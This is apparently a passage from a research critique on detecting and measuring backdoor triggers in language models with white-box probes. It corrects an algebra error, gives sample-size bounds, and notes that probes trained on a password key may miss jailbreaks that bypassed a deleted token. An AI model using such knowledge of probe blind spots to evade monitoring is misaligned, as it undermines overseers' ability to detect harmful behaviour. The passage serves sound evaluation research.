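The proof contains an algebra error in the step that estimates how much harm triggers and other prompts do. Suppose 1% of prompts are triggers, only triggers do harm, and the probe classifies both kinds correctly 90% of the time. The true average harm is 0.01, but the proposed estimate converges to about −0.008 even with unlimited data, so the theorem does not hold as written.

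The estimate of how common triggers are is sound, and it needs fewer prompts:

$$
m \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2\gamma^2 t^2}
$$

For the same values, this is about 29,000 prompts. The number grows with the inverse square of probe quality, so it rises to 1.8 million with a γ of 0.1. Measuring rare triggers is still impractical, because estimating their share to within one in a million would take about three trillion prompts even with the better probe.

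White-box access therefore helps most when triggers are common in use but rare in tests. The evaluator also needs prompts from real use, which don't exist before release. If she substitutes other prompts, the estimate can be wrong by as much as the two prompt distributions differ, and attackers' prompts are the most likely to differ.

She also has to know γ, and measuring the probe's sensitivity requires known triggers. For a password lock, the developer can provide the key. But a probe that detects the key may not detect a jailbreak. The prompts that bypassed Africa and Holmes's deleted token did not reproduce the token's internal state, so a probe trained on that state would probably have missed them.
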